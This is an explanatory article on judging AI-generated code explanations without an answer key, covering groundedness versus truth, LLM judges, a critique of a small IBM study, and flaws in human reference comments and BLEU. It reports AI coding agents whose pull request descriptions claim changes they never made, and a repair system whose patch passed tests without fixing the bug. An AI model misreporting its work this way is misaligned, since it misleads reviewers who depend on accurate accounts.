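# Evaluating AI-generated explanations without ground truth: developer studies, human references and hallucination rates

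## What makes an explanation good when there is no correct answer to compare it with?

An AI-generated code explanation is a prose description of part of a program, written for a software developer by a large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates text. It may cover what a piece of code does, why the code exists, why a build failed (a build turns source code into a program that runs), or how a change fixes a bug. Developers rely on such explanations when they take over unfamiliar code and when they decide whether to accept a change. A wrong explanation may lead them to delete a line the program needs or approve a fix that doesn't work.

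Researchers usually judge a model's output against ground truth, meaning an agreed correct answer. Many explanations of code have no agreed answer to compare them with, and a single correct one may not exist. This problem is worse for some kinds of explanation than for others. The function below adapts a leap-year example from *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) and adds an invented special case for the year 1900. The % operator gives the remainder of a division, so `year % 4 == 0` means the year is divisible by 4.

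```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    if year == 1900:
        return True
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A developer might want any of these explanations:

- What it does: "The function returns True for years that divide by 4, except century years that do not divide by 400. It also returns True for 1900."
- Why the special case exists: "The accounting team's old spreadsheet program treats 1900 as a leap year. The special case keeps imported dates in step with it."
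- How a bug was fixed: "Imported dates came out one day late, because the spreadsheets count a 29 February 1900 that the calendar does not have. The fix makes the function count that day too."

Anyone can test the description of what the function does by running it on 1900, 2023, 2024 and 2100. It should return True, False, True and False, and any other result would refute the description. Running the program doesn't show why the special case is there, and only the history shows that it was deliberate. Since 1900 was not a leap year, a newcomer who hadn't seen that history would reasonably take those two lines for a mistake and remove them.

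The account of the bug fix is partly testable, since a developer can remove the two lines, import a spreadsheet and see the dates slip. But a repair can pass its tests even if its explanation is wrong, and even if it doesn't fix the bug. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in a Java library, where a function returned stored text without first checking that there was any. ReInFix, an LLM-based repair system, explained the bug correctly and added the missing check. ThinkRepair, a rival system, wrongly explained that returning the stored text was itself the error, and its patch passed every available test without fixing the bug.

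*Developer-Intent Driven Code Comment Generation* (2023) uses a finer classification. It sorts programmers' comments into what, why, how to use, how it is done, and property (a condition that must hold before or after the code runs), with a separate group for vague comments. *Optimizing Knowledge Utilization for Multi-Intent Comment Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the same scheme. For evaluation, the important distinction is between claims that can be checked against the code alone and claims about what people intended.

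### Where the reasons are

Nobody can check a "why" explanation unless somebody wrote the reason down. Software developers record each set of changes as a commit with a short message, report bugs and requests in issues, and propose and discuss changes in pull requests. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) traced the reasons behind 63 commits from five open-source Java projects. One commit to OkHttp, a library for making web requests, removed support for a network feature called ALPN. Its message gives the goal ("Dropping ALPN support") but not the reason. The researchers had to piece together the reason, a crash on Android phones, from a code comment and two issues. Across the sample, no single kind of record consistently contained the goal, the need and the rejected alternatives together. The researchers had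 excluded very large and mixed commits to keep cases where a reason was likely to be present and traceable, so the average commit may well be less well documented.

Some projects do better. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (2024), which covers one memory-management component of Linux, 98.9% of commits contain some rationale, though a single sentence is enough to count. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022) found that developers sometimes leave the reason out on purpose, when it is common sense or the change itself makes it plain. But the reason may not be obvious to someone new to the code years later.

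Other reasons are never written down. In 2006 LaToza, Venolia and DeLine reported, from two surveys and eleven interviews, that developers spent great effort recovering code knowledge that existed only in their colleagues' memories. *Lore* (2026) uses the term "Decision Shadow" for what is lost when a commit keeps only the final change: the problem, the rejected options and the known weaknesses.

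AI coding agents, which write and submit changes themselves, could in principle leave a better record because the developer and the agent discuss the plan in writing. But *Tracybot* (2026) points out that the developer then commits the code and not the conversation. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) also rarely found agents' plans saved in the expected places in public projects, and developers had revised only seven of the 85 plan files it examined after first committing them.

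### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty, which they call the oracle problem, long before LLMs. A test gives a program an input and compares the output with the correct one. The test oracle is the part that decides whether the output is correct. Often no expected output is available, or working it out by hand takes too much work.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. Nobody can know this oracle outside trivial cases, but it provides a standard for judging real ones. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In general, no oracle is both. When specifications and automatic checks are not enough, the last resort is a person who knows informally what the program should do.

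An explanation has no expected output to compare it with, so the oracle problem applies here too, with an added complication. Once people agree on the rule, the leap-year function has one right result for each year, but good explanations of the function can differ in wording and emphasis. Even someone who knew every relevant fact could not write down a single expected text.

People may not agree on the rule either. A developer who goes by the calendar will say `is_leap_year(1900)` should return False, but one who maintains an import from spreadsheets that count 1900 as a leap year will say it should return True. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single ground-truth oracle for a software system, because engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct.

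Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. They list seven possible sources of authority: a specification, the current code and its tests, an earlier version, a separate implementation, criteria that a person supplies, obvious failures such as crashes, and the model's own knowledge. Just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed reach a verdict without a specification. They rank the sources by conceptual argument, not by measured error rates, but the ranking clears up a common confusion about the LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output. The term "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict was obtained, but not whether it rests on a specification, a person's criteria or what the judge learned in training.

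### Grounded is not the same as true

The word "hallucination" is similarly ambiguous. According to *FaithBench* (2024), it can mean either text that world knowledge does not support or text that departs from the material the model received. In its example, a source passage states that water has a smell, so a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination in the second sense, although it is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness to the source, and keeps factuality separate.

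Here a hallucination is a claim in an explanation that the material given to the model does not support. Groundedness means having that support, claim by claim. *Uncovering Code Insights* (Nevo, Raz and Yorav, 2025), the IBM Research study that called its system's explanations free from hallucinations, uses "hallucination" in the same way.

Suppose the developer who added the special case for 1900 wrote in the pull request that accounting imports its spreadsheets every month, and accounting has since replaced the old program. People rarely correct old pull requests, so an LLM given this one may well answer that "the special case is needed for accounting's monthly import". That explanation is false, even though the supplied material supports all of it. Now suppose the two lines still matter because auditors open the old files once a year, which one maintainer knows but nobody wrote down. An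 explanation that gave this reason would be true but ungrounded, and a strict checker would mark it as a hallucination.

Project records can also be false from the start. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by AI agents and found a serious mismatch between the description and the code in 406 (1.7%). This is not a full count, because the automatic score they used detected only 55% of the misaligned cases in a hand-labelled sample. When the researchers classified 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by hand, the most common fault (45.4%) was describing changes the agent had never made. An explanation that repeated such a description could be grounded in the project record and still be false.

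Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define the two criteria formally in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under the groundedness criterion, a model's answer contains a hallucination if it makes any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under the truth criterion, it contains one if it makes any claim that the reference contradicts, or any specific factual claim that is false. A true claim that the reference neither supports nor contradicts is therefore a hallucination only under the groundedness criterion.

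To see how much this matters, the researchers had LLM judges mark 900 answers to general questions under differently worded instructions. Three LLMs had written the answers, and a human annotator had already marked them for factual correctness. The annotator marked 147 of the 300 answers from one model, Mistral-7B, as correct. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those 147 as hallucinated with the groundedness wording and 40 with the truth wording. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 with the groundedness wording and 24 with the truth wording, so the two judges gave quite different results under the same groundedness wording. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless we know which criterion the checker applied.

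These were short trivia-style answers, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that groundedness is often the right target when a system has to work from supplied documents. Code explanation is such a task, but an old pull request can't be assumed correct in the way a trivia benchmark's reference answers mostly can. An explanation of code may therefore be grounded in the pull request and still be false, or be true without being grounded in it. *HalluLens* (2025) notes more generally that text can agree with its source and still be false when knowledge goes out of date.

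### Other things a reader wants

An explanation can be true and grounded and still be bad. The table lists six qualities of a good explanation and shows how an explanation of the leap-year function can fall short on each.

| Quality | Question | An explanation that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is it so? | "The function returns False for 1900." |
| Groundedness | Does the supplied material support each claim? | The auditors' yearly visit, when no document mentions it |
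| Completeness | Does it leave out something that matters? | The rule about dividing by 4, without the exception for 1900 |
| Relevance | Does it bear on what the reader is trying to find out? | A history of the Gregorian calendar |
| Clarity | Can this reader follow it? | The last line of the function restated in formal logic |
| Usefulness | Does it help the reader do the job? | "This function checks for leap years." |

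The last entry is true, grounded and clear, but it adds nothing to what a developer can learn from the function's name. Unlike truth, usefulness also depends on the reader, so a beginner might find the same entry helpful.

Studies often combine several of these qualities into one score. Gong and colleagues used a score that gives 40% of its weight to whether the files a description mentions really changed, 30% to whether its length suits the amount of changed code, and 30% to whether its language fits the type of task. An invented change and an omitted one can both lower the same score, though they mislead a reviewer in different ways. The researchers acknowledge that a short, accurate description may also lose points.

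### Explaining code and explaining oneself

The explanations discussed so far concern things anyone can inspect, such as code, a failed build or a bug. A model can also explain its own reasoning, and that explanation can be judged by whether it matches the process inside the model that produced the output. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want coding systems to justify the code they write, with justifications that agree with what the program does and accurately reflect the system's internal process. They warn that a model's written reasoning can read well without corresponding to its actual behaviour. Researchers also call accuracy about the internal process faithfulness, which is easily confused with faithfulness to a source document.

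Both tasks can arise when an AI agent wrote the code. A developer who asks why a line exists may want to know the requirement behind it, which the prompt might contain. Or they may want to know what led the model to choose that line over another, which can't be determined from any project record. ThinkRepair's explanation was wrong on the external question because it misdescribed the bug, regardless of what happened inside the model.

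### Substitutes for an answer key

Without ground truth, researchers use three substitutes. They can have a person write a reference explanation and score the generated one by how closely it matches the reference. They can show the generated explanation to developers and either collect ratings or measure whether the developers work better with it. They can also automate the check, for instance with an LLM judge that compares each claim with the supplied material, or with metamorphic testing, which looks for contradictions between a model's answers to related inputs.

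All of these methods could misjudge an explanation of the special case for 1900. If the person who wrote the reference had never heard of the auditors, an explanation that mentioned them would get no credit for it. A developer new to the project could not tell that the monthly import had stopped, and might rate the outdated explanation as clear and helpful. An LLM judge given only the old pull request would have no reason to reject it.

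## How did one small study conclude that its explanations were free from hallucinations?

Nevo and colleagues used two of these three substitutes. Their system uses an LLM judge to screen its explanations, and they asked developers who knew the code for feedback. They rejected the third, human-written references. They released the work as a seven-page workshop paper in November 2025.

The system takes an ordinary LLM explanation of what some code does and adds a short "insight" about why the code is there. In the paper's first example, the code sets the number of session keys (keys that encrypt a connection) to zero. The ordinary explanation describes that step and what session keys are. The insight adds that developers had to disable the keys because introducing them had caused a problem.

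### From project history to an insight

The system starts with a file and a range of line numbers. It runs `git log`, which lists a project's past commits, and keeps the commits that changed those lines. It drops any commit it treats as trivial, meaning one that only deleted lines, edited comments or text strings, or renamed a variable. For each remaining commit, it requests the related pull request and any linked issues from GitHub, a website that hosts code projects.

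Next it removes empty descriptions, checklists and standard wording, truncates long descriptions, and groups the rest by pull request, with each one's issues and commits. This keeps the model's input short, but it also limits the information available for insights. If a developer gave the reason for a decision at the end of a long description, or in a commit that only deleted lines, the model may never receive it.

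The code and its history then go into a prompt. In the paper's example, the model has to act as an experienced developer helping a junior colleague and briefly explain why the code is needed, citing only the most important pull requests and issues. The code belongs to a tool that checks cloud firewall rules. Its history contains one pull request, one commit, and an issue requesting a warning about useless rules.

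Finally, another LLM judges the insight against the same code and history. The team wanted to show a high-quality insight or none at all, so if the insight fails, the developer sees only the ordinary explanation.

### Thirty samples to test the judge

The judge gives an explanation 0 if it is acceptable, 1 for a single hallucinated claim, 2 for several, and 3 if it is malformed, for instance because it repeats itself or merely restates the history. When Nevo and colleagues simply asked a model for this score, the results were inconsistent. They got more reliable verdicts by having the model list the explanation's factual claims first and then check each one. They compared four designs:

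- Judge1 uses one prompt that asks for the score.
- Judge2 uses one prompt with a sequence of steps: check the form, list the claims, check each claim, give the score.
- Judge3 uses one prompt with two separate tasks, one for form and one for hallucinations.
- Judge4 gives those two tasks to the model in separate prompts.

The team labelled the 30 explanations in the test set by hand, marking 17 as acceptable, 9 as containing hallucinations and 4 as malformed. To get enough bad explanations, they used smaller, older models and deliberately added some hallucinations themselves. One hallucinated sample describes a function as part of a codebase that creates cloud resources, when the real tool only analyses existing ones.

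Judge4 did best. The team reported percentages, and only one set of counts fits them:

| Judge4's result | Reported | Count | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that matched the human label | 87% | 26 of 30 | 69% to 96% |
| Hallucinated explanations flagged (sensitivity) | 89% | 8 of 9 | 52% to 99.7% |
| Acceptable explanations flagged as hallucinated (false alarms) | 18% | 3 of 17 | 4% to 43% |
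| Malformed explanations caught | 100% | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |

The intervals, which are not in the paper, show the range of true rates consistent with each count. A judge that catches barely half of all hallucinations could still catch 8 of 9 by luck. Exact intervals are somewhat wider than necessary, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 57% to 98% for 8 of 9. They warn against using the familiar plus-or-minus formula on small samples, which here would put the upper limit at 109%.

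An interval can't correct for an unrepresentative test set. Planted hallucinations may be easier or harder to catch than those a newer model produces by itself, and nobody can tell which from these 30 samples.

The ranking of the four designs is even less certain. One sample moves a judge's sensitivity by 11 percentage points for hallucinated explanations and by 25 for malformed ones. Judge2 also flagged 8 of the 9 hallucinated explanations. Judge3 and Judge4 both got 26 of 30 right on what the team called usability, meaning agreement with the human on whether an explanation was fit to show. Judge4 was therefore more accurate than Judge3 only because it named the type of fault correctly more often, which makes no difference to what a developer sees.

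All four judges marked the same samples, so a comparison between any two depends on the samples that only one of them got right. If two equally good judges differ on two such samples, the same judge will be right on both half the time. A judge that won every disagreement would need at least six wins for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Nevo and colleagues conclude that Judge4 "consistently outperformed" the single-prompt designs, but 30 samples are too few to establish that. They also don't mention retesting Judge4 on new samples, and the highest of four scores on the same data tends to overstate how good that design is.

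In *Beyond Blind Spots*, another IBM Research team (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges from IBM's production pipeline on programs in COBOL, an old business language. The judges caught only about 45–63% of the errors. Finding faults in a program is probably harder than comparing a claim with a supplied text, but 8 of 9 is too small a sample to rule out a sensitivity near 63%.

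An imperfect judge can still be a useful filter. The team did not report how often the system hallucinates before filtering, but suppose that 10% of its raw insights contain a hallucination and that Judge4 performs as it did in the test. Out of 1,000 insights, about 11 of the 100 hallucinated ones and 741 of the 900 sound ones would reach developers, so about 1.5% of the insights they saw would contain a hallucination. If the judge caught only 52% of hallucinations, the figure would be about 6%. At either rate, a small group of developers might well see no hallucinations, even if the system still produced some.

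### What the maintainers were asked

When evaluating the system as a whole, Nevo and colleagues chose not to compare its insights with human-written explanations. They argued that the purpose of a piece of code is subjective and has no definitive ground truth. People also tend to include things that appear in neither the code nor its GitHub history, and different authors emphasise different aspects.

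The team asked the people who maintain the code how useful and accurate the explanations were. The study covered six repositories, four open-source and two internal. From each one, the team randomly chose between four and ten snippets, ranging from a few lines to an entire class. Maintainers assessed two generated explanations per snippet, one based on the code alone and one that also used the GitHub history.

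Every participating developer identified at least one explanation where the history added something valuable. That is encouraging, but the standard is low, since a developer who found one good insight among ten would meet it. The abstract describes the insights as "often" helpful, but the paper gives no count to support this.

The team reported no hallucinations. The only inaccuracies they saw were explanations that overemphasized pull request details that weren't central to the code's purpose. They found that the model still picked out the most relevant information for snippets from a large project with hundreds of related records. The slowest case they noted, a snippet with 56 commits, 36 pull requests and 95 issues in its history, took over a minute.

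Whether overemphasis counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Suppose the pull request that added the special case for 1900 also tidied up a test file, and the insight reads "these lines were added as part of a test clean-up". One checker might call that a true detail given too much weight, while another might call it a hallucination because nothing in the pull request supports it as the reason for the lines. The paper doesn't explain who decided this or by what rule, and a stricter rule might have produced a number above zero.

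The maintainers' verdict deserves to be taken seriously. Random selection kept the team from choosing only snippets that suited the system, and maintainers know things that an outsider would have to look up. For example, a maintainer of the cloud tool in the judge's test set would probably see at once that the tool doesn't create resources, whereas a newcomer reading one function might think it does.

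### What the paper leaves out

Several facts that a reader would need in order to weigh the result are missing:

- How many developers took part.
- How many insights they saw. Six repositories with four to ten snippets each gives between 24 and 60 snippets. If the judge was switched on during the study, it may have withheld some insights, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it was.
- What instructions the developers had for checking claims, and whether they saw the pull requests and issues that the model had used.
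- Whether more than one person checked each insight, and how often the checkers agreed.
- Which LLMs wrote and judged the insights.

Sun and colleagues built Argus, a system that recovers the reasons for code changes. They report that 12 Java developers assessed its output for 18 commits.

In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) require researchers who rely on human checks to define what they are measuring and describe how they measured it, and recommend reporting agreement between checkers. They first submitted the guidelines in August 2025, less than three months before the IBM paper came out, so it would be harsh to fault the IBM team for not following them. But the guidelines help rank the paper's omissions by seriousness. Baltes and colleagues consider missing recruitment details less critical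 than missing instructions, because without the instructions a reader may be unable to assess whether the judgments are valid.

The missing instructions matter a great deal because Nevo and colleagues asked the maintainers about accuracy, while the LLM judge checks groundedness. Someone who knows a project well will naturally judge from memory whether an explanation is true. They would probably accept a true claim that appears nowhere in the supplied history, though it is a hallucination by the team's own definition. The team had rejected human references partly because people bring in outside knowledge, and maintainers bring in the same knowledge when they check an insight. This knowledge makes them good at catching false claims but less suited to checking groundedness, unless they have the model's sources in front of them.

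### How the claim grew

Nevo and colleagues word their main finding in four ways. In the introduction, they write that "None of the users found any hallucinations in the insights," and in the conclusion they similarly report "no observed hallucinations". Both statements describe what the people in the study noticed, and nothing in the paper contradicts them.

In the results section, this becomes "none of the real-world examples exhibited hallucinations", a claim about the explanations themselves that holds only if the maintainers missed nothing. In the abstract, Nevo and colleagues go further and write that the user study "indicates" that insights, when the system generates them, "are free from hallucinations", which includes insights that nobody checked. Even if the maintainers had seen 60 independent insights, the most the design allows, and missed nothing, the true hallucination rate could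 still be about 5%.

The abstract qualifies its claim about helpfulness with "often" but does not qualify its claim about hallucinations in the same way. It is cautious in other respects, using "indicates" rather than "proves" and calling the user study "small scale". The study does support a claim that would have fitted in the same space: "Maintainers of six projects reported no hallucinations in the insights they reviewed."

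## Why are human-written explanations an unreliable answer key?

Nevo and colleagues decided against human-written references because people disagree about the purpose of code and bring in knowledge from outside it. Other research supports both objections and adds a more basic one, that the reference may be wrong.

Most of the evidence about reference explanations for code comes from code summarization, the task of describing in a sentence or so what a function does. Researchers in that field usually compare a generated summary with a single reference, the comment that the original developers wrote (Mastropaolo and Di Penta, 2023, *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques*). They can collect hundreds of thousands of these comments from public projects, but the developers did not write them as an answer key.

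### References that are wrong or out of date

*Are We Building on the Rock?* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined four widely used benchmarks, which are shared datasets for training and testing models. Nine people sorted 1,600 pairs of functions and comments and identified 12 kinds of fault, which the researchers call noise. The team then wrote a rule-based program to find the same faults in the full datasets.

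| Benchmark | Pairs with any noise | Pairs with a faulty comment | Most common fault in the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funcom (Java) | 65.8% | 40.9% | Names of variables broken into separate words |
| TLC (Java) | 41.9% | 25.4% | Extra text run into the first sentence |
| CSN (Java part) | 37.2% | 36.1% | Leftover formatting tags and web links |
| PCSD (Python) | 31.2% | 26.5% | Sentences cut short |

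Most of these faults come from careless extraction. Funcom keeps only the first line of one comment, "returns the high value", and drops the rest, "for an item within a series". In TLC, the reference for a function that opens a file is "description of the method". Other faults are in the code rather than the comment. For example, 29.8% of Funcom consists of routine functions that programming tools generate automatically. None of the 12 categories covers a well-formed comment that misdescribes its function, so the range of 31% to 66% does not estimate how many comments are false.

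The rules had an F1 score of at least 93% in every category on hand-labelled examples. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of faults found. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the team kept adjusting the rules until they passed 90% on the examples set aside for testing, and several categories had fewer than ten such examples. But rules can easily recognise a stray tag or a cut-off sentence, so the totals are probably about right.

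Yang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders*, looked for the more serious fault, a comment that no longer matches its code. They trained a classifier to detect such comments, using the histories of Java projects. If a developer had changed a function and its comment together, they labelled the old comment inconsistent with the new code, and if the developer had changed only the function, they labelled the comment consistent. On test examples labelled this way, 92% of the comments the classifier flagged were inconsistent, and it found 81% of all the inconsistent comments. The labels are imperfect because developers forget to update comments and sometimes reword ones that were already right.

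The researchers ran the classifier on 4,985 functions from the version of TLC that Shi and colleagues released. It flagged 15.05% of the human comments as inconsistent with their code, but only 0.52% of the comments GPT-4-Turbo wrote for the same functions.

The second figure is suspiciously low, because the classifier's test results imply that it wrongly flags about 6% of consistent comments. It should therefore have flagged about 6% of GPT-4-Turbo's comments even if all of them were perfect, so its error rate must depend on the kind of comment. GPT-4-Turbo received only the function and a request for a one-sentence description, so it probably restated the code in most cases, and a restatement is easy to match to the code. A human comment that gives a reason or refers to another part of the project is harder to match. Some of the 15% may be comments of this kind rather than stale ones.

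The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Student programmers rated a sample of the comments for consistency with the code, without knowing the source of each one. GPT-4-Turbo's comments averaged 4.02 out of 5, and the human-written ones averaged 3.35.

An outdated reference can cause a correct explanation to be marked wrong. For example, if the reference still gives the monthly import as the purpose of the 1900 special case, an explanation will lose marks for correctly stating that those imports have ended.

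### Several explanations can be right

Even a correct reference is only one of the explanations someone could reasonably have written. Researchers have studied this closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People label the second sentence as true given the first, false, or possibly either, and then explain their choice, so researchers can see whether people who agree on the answer also agree on the reason.

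People who choose the same label can have different reasons for it. For *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) built LiveNLI, a set of 122 sentence pairs with at least ten explanations each. In one pair, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." Two people called the second sentence false, one because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other because anyone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. The researchers found the same label given for different reasons in 16 of the 122 pairs. They had mostly chosen pairs on which people were known to disagree, so the share among ordinary sentences could be different.

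A later scheme called LiTEx sorts explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as noting that the first sentence doesn't mention something or drawing on world knowledge. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LiveNLI and a similar dataset, VariErr, comparing four people in each. When all four chose the same label, pairs of their explanations used the same kind of reasoning 62% of the time in LiveNLI and 76% in VariErr. The wording overlapped far less, with pairs sharing only about 10–12% of their two-word sequences.

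An explanation also depends on the evidence its author has seen. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) asked people to judge a sentence against a written caption, and later against the photograph the caption describes. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations, all for items where the pattern of disagreement had changed between caption and photograph. The person kept the same label but gave a new reason in 157 pairs, and kept both the label and the reason in 234. Similarly, a developer who has read only the code may explain a function differently from one who has also read the pull request, even if they agree about what the function does.

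Human explanations also reflect the habits of the people who write them. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell which of four people had produced a label and its explanation. Accuracy was about 57% from a single example, compared with 25% for guessing, and rose to 96.4% when 50 examples were averaged together. If one person writes the answer key, scoring against it will therefore partly reward explanations that resemble that person's.

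There is similar evidence for explaining programs, though that is a different task from comparing two sentences. In *WatChat*, Chandra, Collins and colleagues (2024) built a system that explains surprising behaviour in JavaScript, a programming language, and in Git, the tool that keeps a project's history. For example, adding two empty lists in JavaScript produces an empty piece of text. A good explanation needs two facts: the plus sign turns lists into text, and an empty list becomes empty text.

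To see how people explain such things, the team asked 25 volunteers to answer emails from imaginary colleagues. Four of the researchers then independently judged whether each explanation made any false claim and, if it made none, noted which points it covered. In the Git cases, several misunderstandings could have caused the same surprise. The volunteers together covered a variety of points, but each typically covered only some of them. If one volunteer's answer had been the reference, valid points that appeared only in other answers would have received no credit.

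The coders judged 6% of the human explanations incorrect, compared with 35% of those from a 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4's explanations were about five times as long, and a single false claim made an explanation count as incorrect, so length may account for part of the gap. With a 6% error rate, even explanations people write on request need checking before anyone uses them as an answer key.

### Scoring by shared words

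These differences between authors matter most when researchers score an explanation by the words it shares with the reference. The best-known score of this kind is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts how many of the generated text's sequences of one, two, three and four words also occur in the reference. If p₁ to p₄ are the four shares that match, then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

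BP, the brevity penalty, is less than 1 if the generated text is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100.

Take the leap-year function without its special case for 1900, and suppose the reference is "returns true if the given year is a leap year". Compare two candidates:

- Correct: "checks whether February has 29 days that year"
- Wrong: "returns true if the given year is not a leap year"

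| Length of sequence | Matches for the correct summary | Matches for the wrong summary |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 1 of 8 | 10 of 11 |
| Two words | 0 of 7 | 8 of 10 |
| Three words | 0 of 6 | 6 of 9 |
| Four words | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| BLEU | 0 | 70 |

The correct summary shares only the word "year" with the reference, while the wrong one copies the reference and adds "not". Many versions of BLEU use smoothing to avoid zeros when scoring single sentences, which would raise the correct summary's score a little but leave it far below 70.

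This example is contrived, but the same reversal occurs in real data. Of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested, GPT-4-Turbo had the lowest BLEU score (11.2) and the highest average rating from people (4.03 out of 5). Three older models built for code summarization had the highest BLEU scores, around 22, and the lowest ratings, around 3.3. When sentences were compared by meaning instead of wording, all six LLMs scored above the three older models, as they did in the human ratings. Scores based on meaning penalize paraphrases less, but they still treat the reference as correct.

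Averages over many examples are more stable than single scores, but small differences between them mean little. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) describes how Roy and colleagues tested this for code summaries. People rated the output of five models on 383 Java functions, using a scale from 0 to 100. Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so the researchers created artificial models by replacing some of a model's summaries with better or worse ones from the others. They then checked whether a difference between two models' scores matched a difference in people's ratings. When the scores differed by less than two points, none of the measures reliably predicted which model people would prefer. With larger differences, METEOR, another word-matching score, became reliable, but BLEU scores still often differed between models that people rated about the same.

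### Knowledge from outside the code

One way to test an answer key is to see how well competent people score on it. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) did this in *Code Structure Guided Transformer for Source Code Summarization* while evaluating their own model, SG-Trans. They asked four postgraduates, each with more than five years of development experience, to summarize 80 short Java and Python functions without seeing the stored comments. The participants could not understand two of the functions. The researchers scored the other summaries against the stored comments, and three other people rated the summaries for adequacy, or how much of the function's meaning they preserved.

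| | BLEU, people | BLEU, SG-Trans | Adequacy, people (out of 5) | Adequacy, SG-Trans (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 19.04 | 77.06 | 4.38 | 3.62 |
| Python | 23.63 | 75.09 | 4.39 | 3.24 |

By BLEU the model was three to four times as good as the people, yet the raters preferred the people's summaries in both languages.

The model's scores on these 80 functions are unusually high. On the full test sets, it scored only about 46 for Java and 33 for Python. The 80 functions were all under 250 characters long, and 23.6% of the Java test set consists of duplicates, so the model may have been trained on some of the answers. But the researchers found no duplicates in the Python data, and the model's 33 on the full Python test set is still higher than the 23.63 people scored, although on different functions.

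Part of the gap comes from wording. For a function that turns text into a date, one participant wrote "parse the dateStr as a date instance", while the stored comment is "parse string to datetime". Both are right, but they share only the word "parse". SG-Trans had an advantage because it had trained on tens of thousands of comments from the same collection and could learn their stock phrases.

Missing knowledge explains another part. One Python function, `Thing2Literal`, only passes its input to another function, `string_literal`. According to the stored comment, it converts something "into a sql string literal" (SQL is a language for querying databases), but nothing in the function mentions databases. The original developer knew the rest of the project, while the participant could only guess from the name and wrote "return the literalness of a string".

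If a model received only this function and mentioned SQL in its summary, a groundedness check should flag the word, but the same word would raise the summary's score in a comparison with the reference.

The problem is likely to be worse for explanations of why code exists, since the reason is often outside the code. A maintainer writing a reference for the 1900 special case might well mention the auditors' yearly visit. A system given only the pull request would have no access to this information and would lose marks for leaving it out. That is fair if the aim is to measure how much a developer would learn from the explanation, but not how well the system used its material.

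### Do human explanations help a model?

In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) tested whether human explanations help a language model choose the right answer, rather than assuming they are a gold standard. They used two small models, T5 and BART, and five datasets of common-sense questions and natural language inference. Each model answered the questions under three conditions: without explanations, with explanations only at test time, and with explanations in both training and testing.

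On e-SNLI, a large inference dataset, T5 got 90.7% of answers right without explanations. Adding human explanations only at test time cut accuracy to 67.6%, but training with them as well raised it to 98.1%. Both models did worse on the same three of the five datasets when the explanations appeared only at test time, but improved on all five when training included them too.

The same explanation can therefore hurt or help a model, depending on whether the model has been trained to use it. Yao and colleagues suspect that negative phrasing confused the untrained models, because people often explain a label by saying what the first sentence does not establish.

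Results on a dataset called CoS-E also count against judging explanations by their overlap with human-written ones. Some researchers had criticised the dataset as noisy, and when one group wrote new explanations for it, these had a very low BLEU score (a measure of word overlap) against the originals. Yet training with the original explanations raised accuracy by 18 to 28 percentage points.

Whether an explanation helps a model answer correctly is still a poor test of whether the explanation is true. On ECQA, where the explanations discuss every possible answer, T5's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 98.9% when it was given them, most likely because they reveal the correct answer. The researchers also warn that a high score on their measure may not match quality as people perceive it.

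### Better ways to use human explanations

"Human-written" can mean comments that researchers collect from old projects or explanations that people write for a study. In Yang and colleagues' study, raters preferred GPT-4-Turbo's comments to collected ones. In Gao and colleagues' study, they preferred freshly written summaries to those from SG-Trans, a much weaker model than GPT-4-Turbo. Because the models differ so much, the two results don't isolate the effect of writing on request, but they do show that faults in old comments don't prove that people explain code badly. Mastropaolo and Di Penta also cite an experiment by Stapleton and colleagues in which 45 students and professionals understood functions better with human-written summaries than with generated ones. BLEU scores did not correlate with how well the participants did.

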